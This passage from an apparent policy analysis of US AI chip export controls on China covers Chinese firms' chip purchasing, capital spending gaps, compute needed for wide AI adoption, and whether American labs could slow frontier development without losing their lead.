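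The controls probably changed the behaviour of private companies more than that of the state. Beijing had long wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, but a laboratory that could order the best Nvidia chips had little reason to. Since 2022 even companies that prefer Nvidia have had to consider what they would do if they lost their supply. Relaxing the controls doesn't remove that worry, because Washington could tighten them again. This helps explain why Beijing kept restricting imports of the H200 after Washington allowed them. Looser controls from the start might have left China more dependent on American chips, but loosening them now is unlikely to do so.

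The argument also applies mainly to controls on finished chips, which give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many chips they can make for those customers. These controls also encourage Chinese substitutes, but those take years to develop. So far the shortage has outweighed the encouragement. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. The controls would backfire this decade only if they provoked an enormous extra effort.

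### What money would buy without controls

Removing all the controls wouldn't close the gap in compute, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Chan told Congress that limited capital, as well as the controls, holds back Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. That is an average of more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's planned annual investment.

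Alibaba's annual budget would buy about 220,000 B300s, at about $80,000 for each chip and its share of the data centre. The average leading American developer already has the equivalent of 1.37 million. Alibaba might well spend more if it could buy any chips it wanted, and the state could help, so the comparison exaggerates how much money would limit China. Still, it suggests that the controls account for only part of the tenfold gap.

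### Spreading AI through the economy

Some analysts think competing to build the best model matters less than competing to put good models to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. In that approach, efficient, cheap models and wide adoption matter more than a lead of a few months.

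In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight parts of the AI industry. They find China dominant in raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and the G7 group dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services and slightly ahead in communications networks. They rate the two sides level in AI models, which is too generous to China if they mean the best models, but reasonable if they mean models good enough for ordinary business.

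For many uses, putting AI to work matters more than having the newest model. A factory that already inspects parts with last year's model gains more than one that hasn't yet bought this year's, and China makes many of the robots, cars and other devices that will use AI. Having the best model matters more where a small advantage decides the outcome. The first country with a model that finds unknown software flaws can exploit them or repair its own systems before anyone else can. A small lead also matters in AI research, because researchers can use a better model to help build the next one.

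Wide adoption also needs chips. Suppose 100 million Chinese office workers each have an AI agent that processes a million tokens a day, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. If the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed and are busy 55 per cent of the time, the agents would need about a million H100s, a fifth of China's compute. An agent that works all day can easily process ten million tokens, and the same workers would then need twice as much compute as China has. Smaller models would need much less. Even so, the controls would slow adoption as well as research, so a country that puts adoption first can't ignore its shortage of chips.

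### If American laboratories slowed down

In 2026 several American AI leaders called for slower development at the frontier, arguing that AI could soon improve itself faster than people can keep it under control. Whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

If American models improved by 7 points a year instead of their recent 14, and Chinese models kept improving by 14, China would close its seven-month gap in about 14 months. But Chinese laboratories might not keep up that pace, since they would have fewer new models to distil and fewer ideas to copy. If they had to do all their own research with a tenth of the compute, the square-root formula suggests that they would advance at about a third of the recent American rate. The American lead would then grow even if American progress had slowed by half.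 The actual result would fall between these two cases, probably closer to catching up at first, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from existing American models for a while.

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its lead in compute would take years to lose, while its lead in models is only a few months. He puts the American compute advantage at 9 to 1 and describes a policy that limits compute for research but not for running finished models. If China used half of its 1 unit for research, the United States could match that and still have 8.5 of its 9 units for other work, 17 times as much as China. Even with equally good models, the United States could then run far more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

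The arithmetic treats the United States as one laboratory. If four competing American companies each matched China's whole research effort, they would use 2 units, and the ratio for other work would be 14 to 1. The room for slowing down also shrinks quickly if the controls fail. If each of the four wanted twice China's total research compute, together they would need a third of all American compute with an American advantage of 12 to 1, but more than all of it with an advantage of 3 to 1.

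The controls also matter for safety. Rhodium describes Anthropic and others as believing that the United States can slow its own development only if it also slows China's, which is an argument for the strictest controls. Parrack is less worried about losing time. He notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might add little delay. He also thinks a slowdown would give laboratories time to protect their models and methods from spies. A three-month pause would shorten the seven-month American lead by at most three months, while the theft of the best model could eliminate it.
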